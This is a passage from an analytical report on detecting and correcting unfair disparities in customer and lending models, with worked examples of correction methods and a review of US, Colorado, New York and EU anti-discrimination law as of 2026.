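Raji and colleagues say their audit process is necessarily slow and meticulous, and they leave open how a firm should decide which systems to audit. A firm could use SIFT to decide, then run an audit of this kind as the full review. Both processes also keep a detailed history. The audit's "design history file", an idea from medical devices, lets someone reconstruct the important decisions about one product. SIFT's records serve the same purpose but are searchable across projects.

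Raji and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who work for a company share its interests. This conflict of interest is greater in SIFT because the project team makes most of the risk assessments itself, although it consults legal and compliance staff.

Checklists depend even more on the team. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist developed with 48 people from 12 technology companies. Most fairness work at those companies was ad hoc and depended on individuals who cared about it. Some participants feared that raising problems would damage their careers, and one said, "I get paid to go fast." Participants thought a formal process would help by giving them a recognised moment to object.

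They also worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking. One predicted that teams would game any item with a numerical target. The final checklist therefore has no thresholds, and teams instead discuss possible harms and define their own criteria. A firm with hundreds of projects can't easily compare these discussions, which is an argument for SIFT's fixed ratios. But teams can calculate a ratio without considering whether the project is a good idea. A sensible process would use the ratios to choose which projects to review, then review those projects through discussion.

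Madaio and colleagues also found that teams commonly tracked revenue, speed and user numbers after launch, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand. The Outcome-involved pipeline could fill this gap. A later study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues), warns that general-purpose checklists can lack the detail a particular team needs. Questions attached to similar past projects might supply that detail.

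A model card is a short document that describes a finished model. According to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), it is partly meant to let people compare models by how well they work for different groups as well as overall. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine sections, which cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, the factors that may affect its performance, the measures used, the test data, the training data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice.

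A card for Team B's retrained model could report the ratio of 0.88 without mentioning the earlier 0.79 or the survey that Team A abandoned. Team B's bias history would show the 0.79, and its project record would link to Team A's history, which covers the survey. The card is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model, while the history is more useful to someone building another one. A firm could produce most of the card from the records SIFT already keeps.

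### Company inventories and automated tests

AT&T now has a process that shares some parts with SIFT, but there is no public evidence that it built SIFT itself. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, includes the design in a catalogue of AI tools, and its entry, *System to Integrate Fairness Transparently (SIFT)*, lists no use cases. This is only weak evidence that SIFT has not been used, because companies submit use cases voluntarily.

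Under AT&T's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024), anyone proposing an AI system first rates its risk as none, low, medium or high, considering seven areas that include unfair bias. A system rated none or low needs documentation but no further review. The company's *AI Risk Self-Assessment Guidance* (2024) suggests that suppliers ask whether the output could have an adverse impact on protected classes. It requires them to keep their answers for five years, which is better than SIFT's practice of deleting abandoned projects. But the people proposing the system have to answer before anyone has measured its effects, and SIFT's early exit has the same weakness.

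AT&T's *Supplier Artificial Intelligence Requirements* (2025) apply to systems that are new, repurposed or significantly altered. An unaltered model could still become less fair as its customers change, and a rule triggered only by alterations would miss this.

AT&T's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page describes a central registry that tracks every AI system in production, and a group of legal, privacy, compliance and other experts who review new uses. PhoneArena's *AT&T trains 50,000 employees in AI, achieves 2x ROI* reports that the company runs more than 600 models. These documents also describe a way of sorting projects by risk, but they do not report how many models AT&T has tested for disparities or what it found.

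Others recommend a similar arrangement. *Best Practice Tools* (2024), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, recommends screening proposed uses for risk, entering them in a registry, checking them for bias during development and monitoring them afterwards. The first item in the UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, updated in February 2026, is whether the organisation keeps a complete record of the AI systems it develops and uses.

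Few companies publish evidence that they do this work. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined the public disclosures of 2,972 companies. About 44% described an AI strategy and 40% reported oversight by the board or a committee, but 72% did not report any AI impact assessment. Some may do assessments without publishing them, so the share that do none is probably lower.

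*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found that, to test for fairness, practitioners often relied on repeated adjustment and user feedback, or on general measures such as accuracy. It describes many of their efforts as inconsistent and ad hoc, partly because the industry lacks tools designed for this kind of testing.

Banks have gone further, and usually rate a model's risk before deciding how thoroughly to test it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people involved in American lending. A lawyer at one institution described an "automatic bias estimator" that modellers can use during development without seeing anyone's race or ethnicity. The institution limits the number of runs because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could infer this information.

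A limit on runs would also make it harder to pass a threshold by repeating the test. Suppose a model's true disparate impact ratio is 0.78, and each test on a new sample has a standard error of 0.02. The model has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 0.80 in one test, but an 82% chance of doing so at least once in ten. A bias history that recorded all ten attempts would let a reviewer see that the model passed by luck.

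## Correcting a disparity and the cost in accuracy

When a full review finds a disparity that the firm can't justify, someone has to decide what to change. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the right correction depends on the disparity's source, and that firms often need to combine several corrections.

### Six places to intervene

| What to change | What the firm needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
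| The target | A recorded outcome closer to the real goal | No better outcome exists, or it has the same bias |
| The data | Time, money and customers' consent | New records repeat the old errors in the outcome |
| The weight of each record | Group labels for the training data | A group has too few records to learn from |
| The training method | Group labels and control over training | The target is wrong, or another company trains the model |
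| The decision rule | Each customer's group, if cut-offs differ by group | The law forbids different cut-offs, or the scores rank one group badly |
| The offer | Authority over the product and its budget | The new offer costs too much or excludes someone else |

Most methods that alter training or adjust the results rely on the recorded outcome as the truth, so they can hide a disparity that comes from the choice of outcome. The hospital model that predicted costs was about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so equalising its errors would have corrected almost nothing. Only training the model to predict something other than cost could have helped.

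A firm doesn't have to collect extra data on everyone. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a lender that spends a limited budget on extra checks for applicants without traditional credit histories. The checks could make its predictions more accurate for those applicants and let it approve more of those who would repay.

Reweighting is cheaper because it uses records the firm already has. If customers over 65 make up 20% of the customer base but only 5% of a survey, the firm can give each of their answers a weight of 4 and each younger customer's answer a weight of 0.84. But if only 50 older customers answered, the results for that group still depend on 50 people, and anything unusual in their answers also gets four times the weight.

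Reweighting can also widen a gap. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested it on models that predict which patients will stop opioid addiction treatment early. The gap in false positive rates between younger and older patients fell from 10.8 to 2.6 percentage points in a logistic regression, but rose from 4.4 to 7.4 points in a neural network.

A firm that controls training can set a strict limit on the disparity or add a penalty that grows with it. A strict limit guarantees that the disparity stays within it on the training data, while a penalty is easier for standard software to handle. Either way, the formula has to measure disparity as the relevant rule does. The four-fifths rule requires the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, but De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate it with a formula that limits the difference between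 the two rates to 0.8, which would allow rates of 90% and 10%.

Changing the decision rule does not change the model. In the telephone company's trial, 260 of 1,000 younger customers and 72 of 400 older ones got the discount. By lowering the cut-off for older customers and raising it for younger ones, the company could give the same total of 332 discounts to 237 younger and 95 older customers, about 23.7% of each group. But if the model is bad at identifying which older customers will leave, many of the 23 extra discounts for older customers will go to people who were not going to leave.

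Sometimes a disparity comes from how an offer is delivered rather than from the model. If older customers miss a discount because they have to claim it in an app, the company can send it by post.

### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing changes the training method by using a second model to detect traces of the protected attribute in the first model's scores. For the retention discount, it would work like this:

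1. The main model, called the predictor, gives each customer in the training data a churn score.
2. The second model, called the adversary, uses only that score to estimate whether the customer is over 65.
3. The software adjusts the adversary to make its estimates of age more accurate.
4. It then adjusts the predictor to make the churn scores more accurate and the adversary's estimates less accurate.
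5. It repeats these steps until the adversary does no better than it could by knowing only how many customers are over 65.

In its simplest form, step 4 minimises

prediction error − *α* × adversary's error,

where a larger *α* puts more weight on hiding age. If the firm wants equal error rates instead of equal selection rates, it also gives the adversary the true outcome. The adversary then succeeds only if the scores reveal age among customers who had the same outcome.

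The firm needs to know customers' ages during training but not when it uses the finished model. Team B used this kind of retraining in the SIFT demonstration, where it improved the ratio for sex but slightly reduced accuracy. The method can fail if the adversary is too simple to detect a real pattern. Training can also become unstable, because each model keeps changing in response to the other. The firm should therefore measure the finished model's disparity directly and not treat the adversary's failure as proof that the disparity is gone.

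### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Accuracy measures how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of whom they affect, so two models can be equally accurate but distribute their mistakes differently. In an invented example, a company has 500 customers in each age group, and 200 in each group later leave.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to customers under 65 | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
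| Offers to customers 65 and over | 140 (28%) | 180 (36%) |
| Mistakes among customers under 65 | 80 | 100 |
| Mistakes among customers 65 and over | 120 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Such models are common because many features carry overlapping information. A model might identify unhappy customers from their complaints or from their falling usage, and small changes in the settings or the training sample can determine which it uses. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on predicting occupations from online biographies. Removing explicit signs of gender reduced the gender gap without lowering overall accuracy, although some of the gap remained.

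A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. To find one, a firm can train many versions with different features, settings and penalties, discard those that perform noticeably worse than the current model, and pick the remaining version with the smallest disparity. Without such a search, the firm will probably miss a less discriminatory model, because ordinary training does not take disparity into account.

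The version that scores best in a search needs a fresh test because it may have scored well by luck, just as a model that is tested repeatedly can pass by luck. If 50 versions all had a true ratio of 0.80 and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.03, the highest measured ratio would typically be about 0.87. A failed search is also weak evidence that no better model exists, because no known quick method is guaranteed to find the least discriminatory one.

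### Forecasting the result of a search

Training many versions of a churn model costs little, but doing the same for a very large model can be prohibitively expensive. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper way to judge whether a fairer alternative exists. Their method is meant for people who sue over discrimination, who may have to prove that the defendant could have used a fairer model even though they have neither access to the defendant's model nor the money to build a rival. A firm could use the same method to decide which of its large models justify a search for a fairer version.

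The method estimates a frontier, the lowest prediction error possible at each level of disparity (Δ, the difference between two groups' average scores). If a model is well above the frontier, another model of the same size should be able to match its error with a smaller disparity.

Cen and colleagues derive a formula for the frontier. With *u* = *c″* − Δ, it is

error = *B* − *c*[*c′* ln(1 − *u*) + (1 − *c′*) ln *u*] + (*c*/2)[*c′u*/(1 − *u*) + (1 − *c′*)(1 − *u*)/*u*].

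Only *B* depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. It has the form

*B* = *C*₁ + *C*₂/*N*^*C*₃ + *C*₂/*D*^*C*₄,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of training records. A larger model or more data therefore lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape. An auditor can train small models on a sample of the data, fit the seven constants, and enter the size of the large model to predict its frontier. Apart from the sample and some test data, the auditor needs only estimates of the large model's *N* and *D*.

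Suppose a large model has an error of 0.40 and a gap of 8 points, and the predicted frontier has a gap of 3 points at the same error. If the forecast is right, a model of the same size could reduce the gap by 5 points without increasing its error.

The researchers tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. They made group membership depend on two of the features, which breaks one of the formula's assumptions. For each of several model sizes, they trained models with 100 different penalties on disparity, three times each. One set of constants fitted the results well but imperfectly, with a size term of 55/*N*^0.7. Under that term, increasing *N* from 1,000 to 10,000 would lower the frontier by about 0.35, and a further increase to 100,000 would lower it by only another 0.07.

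This is encouraging but far from enough for a court or a large budget decision. The researchers varied the size of the model but not the amount of data, and showed that one curve can fit several sizes. Correctly forecasting the frontier of a large model that was not used in the fitting would be a harder test. They say an auditor could train as few as seven models, but seven is just the number of constants in the formula, and their own test used hundreds of models. Several different sets of constants also fitted the same results. The published constants need checking too. The fitted *c″* is 0.1424, so the formula is undefined for larger gaps, yet the researchers' charts cover gaps of at least 0.3.

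Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because the best models an auditor finds will usually be worse than the best possible ones. That is true of the small models, but an error in the extrapolation could make the large model's frontier look better than it is. The method also compares average scores, so it can miss a disparity among the customers who score above the cut-off, as LiFT can when used without a threshold.

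### Corrections designed for customer decisions

*Decision-Centric Fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last problem. If a company offers a discount only to customers with churn scores above 0.70, a customer who scores 0.10 would not get the offer at 0.20 either. Forcing the groups' scores to match across the whole range can therefore reduce accuracy without changing any decision.

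They first train an ordinary model and find what share of customers score above the lowest cut-off the firm might use. If the share is 20%, they train the model again and compare the top 20% of scores in one group with the top 20% in the other. Training minimises

(1 − *λ*) × prediction error + *λ* × distance between the groups' top scores,

where the distance is roughly how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. The firm chooses *λ*. Because the method covers every cut-off above the lowest, the firm can change its budget from week to week without retraining the model.

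De Vos and colleagues compared this with a penalty on all scores, using 20 values of *λ* and three datasets: 7,032 telephone customers, 44,942 customers in a private churn dataset, and 32,561 people in a public census dataset. To vary the bias in the telephone data, they took the customers of one sex who had stayed and relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of them as having left.

With 25% relabelled, the two methods performed about equally well. With 50% or 75%, the narrower penalty gave better combinations of fairness and accuracy, and its advantage grew as the cut-off rose. In both churn datasets, the researchers could reduce the disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy, but in the census data even a small penalty reduced accuracy.

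Part of the advantage may come from the choice of measure, since one of the two fairness measures closely resembles the penalty. The protection also does not extend below the lowest cut-off the firm planned for. If a firm plans for cut-offs above 0.70 and later expands the campaign to everyone above 0.40, it needs a new test.

De Vos and colleagues adjust predictions of who will leave, but for targeting an offer it is more useful to predict whom the offer would persuade to stay. Ascarza and Israeli (2022), cited by Lu and colleagues, designed "bias-eliminating adapted trees" for personalised offers. A tree repeatedly splits customers into groups that respond differently to an offer. Their version also penalises splits that separate people by protected attributes.

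Suppose a discount raises retention by 14 points among customers who pay by check and 6 points among everyone else, and that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second are over 65. If customers are instead split by whether they complained recently, the effects are 13 and 7 points, and about 25% of each group is over 65. An ordinary tree would split by payment method because the effects differ more between those groups. With a large enough penalty, the adapted tree would split by complaints. The company would target the discount a little less precisely, but its offers would depend less on age.

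Lu and colleagues' rule for assigning offers leaves the predictions alone. One of its limits can have the form

share of group A who get the offer ≤ 1.25 × share of group B who get it.

With a matching limit in the other direction, this keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The wholesale club's problem had 2,065,758 customers in 229 ZIP codes and about 2.2 million constraints. The new method took about 74 hours on a powerful computer, and the three standard methods ran out of memory. Without the fairness limits, and with only the limits on the number of offers, one standard method finished in under four minutes.

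Under the same limits, choosing offers for each person was predicted to earn $16 to $23 more per 100 customers than treating everyone in a ZIP code alike, or roughly $330,000 to $480,000 more across the whole customer base. This difference is the value of personalisation within the limits, not the cost of the limits themselves. The predicted profits are also probably too high, because the researchers chose the offers using the same data they had used to estimate customers' responses.

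### What cheap changes achieve

All these methods require specialist work. In *Fairness on a budget, across the board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) test whether eight routine techniques can also reduce disparities. They ran 5,940 experiments on five public datasets. The techniques included duplicating records from a small class, filling in missing values, dropping less useful features and rescaling features to a common range. One dataset came from a Portuguese bank's campaigns to sell deposits, with age and marital status as the protected attributes.

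No technique worked in every case. "Mutation testing", which altered the inputs, for example by adding random noise, most consistently reduced disparities in the recidivism, credit and crime data. Rescaling worked best when the models sorted people, including the bank's customers, into clusters. Duplicating records sometimes helped but had the most erratic effect on performance.

Some of the improvements may not be real. Rescaling reduced one disparity in a random forest trained on the bank's data, but it should have almost no effect on this kind of model. A random forest divides customers by whether a value is above or below some point, and rescaling keeps the values in the same order. Random variation or some other difference between the runs may explain the reduction. In the clustering tests, Parziale and colleagues describe their fairness measures as distances between cluster centres.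 Rescaling every feature to a smaller range would shrink those distances even if no customer were treated differently.

The paper's measure of cost-effectiveness is also hard to use:

(performance before − performance after) / (disparity after − disparity before).

The ratio is positive when performance and fairness both improve, but also when both get worse. It can also become huge when the disparity barely changes. If accuracy falls by one point, the ratio is −0.2 when the disparity falls from 0.10 to 0.05, but −100 when it falls only to 0.0999. This may be why the reported values range from −158.8 to 31.6. Parziale and colleagues advise readers to look at the two changes separately.

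A firm could reasonably try these techniques first, since its engineers already know them. But the "budget" in the title means lost performance, not money or staff time, so the study doesn't show how much of either a firm would save.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

The view that fairness always reduces accuracy has a mathematical basis. If a firm has already found the most accurate model possible, adding a fairness requirement can't increase accuracy and may reduce it.

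De-Arteaga and colleagues reply that fairness and accuracy must trade off only if four assumptions hold: there is a single best model, the data represent the customers, the target is what the firm actually wants, and today's decisions don't affect tomorrow's data. Disparities often arise because one of these assumptions is false. If several models are equally accurate, the firm can choose the fairest without losing accuracy. If a sample contains too few older customers, better data can make the model both fairer and more accurate.

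Biased labels can make fairness and accuracy appear to conflict. De Vos and colleagues relabelled the telephone customers before dividing them into training and test data, so both sets contained false labels. A model could score well partly by reproducing the artificial bias, and removing that bias would seem to reduce accuracy. A firm whose records contain real bias would see the same apparent loss without knowing that the labels were wrong.

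Some corrections improve both fairness and accuracy. De Vos and colleagues found versions of their models that were fairer and more accurate than the original, perhaps because the penalty stopped the model from fitting chance patterns. *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training* reports a similar result for models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism from brain scans. A carefully trained combination of models slightly outperformed a basic neural network, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences in performance between groups. But their test used a strict 1% significance level, so it could have missed real differences.

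Correcting a disparity does reduce accuracy when the model is accurate and the groups differ. If older customers seldom leave, offering both age groups the discount at the same rate means giving some discounts to people who would have stayed anyway. A trade-off can also arise when the data contain little information about one group. If the firm can't collect more, the only way to equalise accuracy may be to make the model less accurate for everyone else.

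Even when there is a real trade-off, the first corrections may cost little. Suppose a discount would bring in an expected profit of $6 from each younger customer just above the cut-off and $5 from each older customer just below it. Moving 23 discounts from the younger customers to the older ones would cost the company $23. Moving many more would cost more per discount, because the company would have to take them from customers with higher expected profits and give them to customers with lower ones. A company can plot the cost against the number of discounts moved and decide how many to move.

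De-Arteaga and colleagues call the usual view short-sighted because it leaves out effects that are harder to measure, such as damage to the firm's reputation. Those effects are plausible, but their size is uncertain, and a manager could use them to justify almost any correction. Even without them, there is a strong case that correcting a disparity doesn't always reduce accuracy. The examples show that a firm can sometimes reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, but not how often, so a firm has to search its own models for such improvements.

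### Making the groups equal by making people worse off

A more serious objection is that a correction can remove a disparity without helping anyone. The telephone company could equalise its selection rates by cutting the younger customers' rate from 26% to 18%. Eighty younger customers would lose the discount and no older customer would gain one, but the disparate impact ratio would rise from 0.69 to 1.

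This happened in the opioid study, where adjusting the cut-offs narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients partly by raising the rate for White patients. In some cases the rate rose for both groups. Adding noise to a model's inputs, as Parziale and colleagues did, could have the same effect, because less informative scores tend to differ less between groups.

Correcting a disparity can also hurt the group it is meant to help. An unnecessary discount does a customer no harm, but a loan they can't repay may lead to debt and a damaged credit record. A lender that approves more people from one group therefore needs to check how those borrowers fare afterwards.

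The objection doesn't rule out every correction, but it does show that a firm should compare each group's results before and after a change, as well as the gap between them. The firm could reject any change that makes one group worse off without making another better off. That rule would exclude the cut to 18% but allow the company to raise the older customers' rate to 26%, which would take 32 more discounts. It would also allow the company to move 23 existing discounts from younger to older customers. Some younger customers would then lose out, and the company would have to judge whether the older customers had at least as good a claim to the discount.

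## What the law requires and what firms do

Most US discrimination law applies only to certain kinds of transaction, so a firm's duties depend largely on what it uses its model to decide. For example, a bank that approved loans using different cut-offs for men and women would probably be breaking US law, but a telephone company that lowers its cut-off for older customers so that more of them get a discount may be breaking no law.

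### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Using a proxy on purpose also counts, as when a lender avoids certain ZIP codes to avoid Black borrowers. Disparate impact is a disparity that results from a neutral practice, whatever the firm intended.

Where the law recognises disparate impact, a disparity is not illegal in itself. A case usually goes through three steps:

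1. The customer or regulator shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The firm shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The customer or regulator can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a disparate impact ratio of 0.70. It defends its model by showing that the scores predict default. If the other side produces a model that predicts default equally well but has a ratio of 0.85, the lender can lose even though its own scores do predict default.

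The two doctrines can conflict. A lender needs some information about its applicants' race to tell whether its model has a disparate impact, but if it uses race to correct the disparity, it may face a claim of disparate treatment. Setting separate cut-offs for different groups carries the most obvious risk. The law is less clear on methods such as adversarial debiasing, which use group labels in training but not when the finished model scores an applicant.

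### Credit, housing and everything else

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds including race, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's detailed rules, known as Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), cover activities including applications, refinancing, servicing, collection and the closing of accounts. The Act therefore applies both to the model a bank uses to approve loans and to the one it uses to decide which late payers to call first. It can also apply to a telephone company that lets customers pay for a handset in instalments, because the legal definition of credit includes buying something now and paying later.

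The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers renting or buying a home and getting a mortgage. Outside credit and housing, federal protection is much more limited. A law from 1866, now called Section 1981, forbids racial discrimination in making and carrying out contracts, but the customer has to prove that the discrimination was intentional. The table summarizes federal law as of December 2026, and state law may be stricter.

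| Decision | Intentional discrimination | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approval or price | Illegal | Illegal if unjustified |
| Credit card, car loan or student loan | Illegal | Disputed |
| Broadband access | Illegal for race, but no specific broadband rule in force | No rule in force |
| Retention discount, call queue or grocery price | Illegal for race, with most other attributes left to the states | No general ban |

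Most of a telephone company's customer models fall in the last row. Fear of a federal lawsuit would give the company a reason to test its credit checks but not its churn scores.

### The change to federal credit rules

For nearly 50 years, Regulation B included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB removed it in a rule that was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination.

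The same rule limits the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from lawyers challenging the rule, the old version stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they marketed loans or chose where to put branches. The change matters for marketing models because a model can seldom select people in those communities without making any statement.

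The rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who may join a special purpose credit programme, which extends credit to people who have lacked access to it. Such programmes were one of the few ways a lender could openly use a protected attribute to reduce a disparity. HousingWire reports that, according to the bureau, few such programmes exist.

The bureau expects lenders to spend less on compliance but has no data to estimate the saving, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the federal government's auditor. The bureau also accepts that some consumers may have weaker legal protection or find it harder to get credit.

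A new regulation doesn't change the Act, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Lower courts have consistently found that it does, as Black and colleagues note in their study of fair-lending programmes. In the old regulation, the government cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress wanted an effects test. Opponents of this reading point to the wording, which bans discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected attribute and does not mention effects.

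Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Four organisations filed one in Washington, DC in May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, are private companies, and BLDS sells statistical analysis to clients that include banks, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test, but that doesn't affect whether their reading of the Act is right. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group filed the other lawsuit on 29 October in the federal court district that includes Boston.

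The Washington plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, so the new version applies to lenders. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts in a later post that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may agree with the bureau.

A lender that stops testing now is therefore taking a risk. Borrowers generally have five years to sue under the Act, so a court could judge a model from 2026 after the Supreme Court had settled the question. The Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This may give the lender a defence, but not against a mortgage claim under the Fair Housing Act or a claim under state law.

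American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules of their own. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument is strong if lenders can comply only by setting different cut-offs by race, but weaker if they can choose between equally accurate models without using race to score applicants.

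### The lost broadband rule

In 2021 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write rules against discrimination in broadband access based on income as well as race, ethnicity, colour, religion and national origin. The FCC's 2023 rule applied to disparate impact, and an accused company had to prove that genuine technical or economic problems justified its practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which challenged the rule, complained in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Appellate Decision Rejecting FCC Overreach* that it covered pricing, credit checks and marketing campaigns. The rule could therefore have applied to several kinds of customer-facing model, and perhaps to AT&T's flat price for slow and fast connections.

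The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the rule on 6 May 2026 in *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. Federal Communications Commission*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026) explains the reasoning. The broadband law has no phrase like the one in the main employment laws, which ban practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers because of a protected attribute. The Supreme Court has read those words to cover effects as well as motives.

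The FCC argued that Congress had also referred to results when it ordered the agency to "prevent" and "eliminate" discrimination. The judges replied that discrimination, in this law, means intentional conduct by a company. They read "eliminate" as an instruction to improve future access, not to fine companies for past decisions. They also found that the FCC had no power over many of the businesses its rule covered, such as contractors.

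Those two faults were so central that the court cancelled the whole rule, including its ban on intentional discrimination. Congress's instruction still stands, so the FCC has to write another rule. According to Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity*, the FCC had never used the old rule against a company, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

The decision also bears on the dispute over credit. The judges relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that courts must interpret laws themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading, so a judge doesn't have to accept the CFPB's new view of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But that Act also lacks the phrase "otherwise adversely affect", so a judge who followed the Eighth Circuit's method might still side with the bureau. The plaintiffs' best reply may be the Fair Housing Act. Its section on mortgage lending lacks the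 phrase too, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact, partly because of how Congress had amended the Act.

### Colorado, New York and the European Union

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required firms to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. The state replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops both duties but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it.

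Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. It covers lending, insurance, housing and health care, among other areas, but not ordinary discounts or call queues. Even for a loan, a firm could meet its duties under the new law without comparing any two groups. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC criticised the removal of the testing requirements.

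New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, covers ordinary shopping. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display a notice saying so. The law exempts some businesses, including insurers, and allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Shoppers learn from the notice that personal data affected the price, but not whether they are being charged more than other people. A retailer could display the notice on every product without knowing whether older customers pay more.

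The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts stricter duties on systems it lists as "high-risk". The main listed systems that private firms use in dealing with customers are models that assess a person's creditworthiness and models that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The list exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it does not include models for churn scores, discounts, or car and home insurance.

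Companies that build high-risk systems must check their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. EU privacy law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, but the AI Act permits a company to use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The company must control access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it after correcting the bias. Age and sex do not count as sensitive data, so a firm can test for differences by either under ordinary privacy rules. As passed, the permission covered only high-risk systems, so a telephone company could not have relied on it to test a churn model by ethnicity.

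The duties for these systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing the duties for credit and insurance models until December 2027 at the latest. EU bodies then reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

### How lenders test their models

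The law has barred American lenders from discriminating for about half a century, and they have used scoring systems for most of that time. Black and colleagues contacted more than 100 people who work in or around lending and interviewed 35 of them, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. They finished collecting data before the CFPB removed the effects test.

Everyone they interviewed at a lender subject to these laws described a dedicated fair-lending team. Methods varied, but the work tended to follow the same order:

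1. Staff rate the model's risk. A model that decides who gets a loan or what it costs is high-risk, while one with little direct effect on customers gets a lighter check.
2. They review the features. They ask whether each one has an understandable connection to creditworthiness and measure how closely it tracks a protected attribute. Lenders often keep a green list of acceptable features, a yellow list of those that need study and a red list of those they ban.
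3. They test the results of the riskiest models. The usual measures include the disparate impact ratio and the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If the averages are 680 and 650 and the standard deviation is 60, the difference is 0.5.
4. If the disparity exceeds the lender's limit, they look for a less discriminatory alternative.
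5. If the lender still wants to use a model with a disparate impact, they often write a justification for regulators. It describes the model, its features, the test results and any alternatives the lender rejected.

The coloured lists serve part of the purpose that Dodwell and colleagues intended for the bias history, because a judgment about one feature carries over to every later model. They share the weakness of SIFT's proxy check, since two features on the green list might together reveal race.

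Risk ratings and tests also depend on choices that can hide a problem. One lawyer's institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treats a model as low-risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. Suppose 12% of one group's borrowers and 8% of another's defaulted in the past. A model that predicts 12% and 8% passes, however few loans the first group gets. If the first group defaulted more often partly because the lender had charged it higher interest, the test's baseline includes the effect of that earlier decision.

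Another lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used standard credit data, because its staff doubted the tests would change anything. Lenders mostly tested by race and sex, although the law covers more attributes. An engineer said firms had little interest in testing for the others because regulators seemed satisfied.

Most participants who described a search for alternatives said their firms removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. A few firms compared thousands of candidates and accepted a 1% to 2% loss in performance. One participant who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer had hardly seen two institutions do the work the same way.

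### Examinations as the main driver

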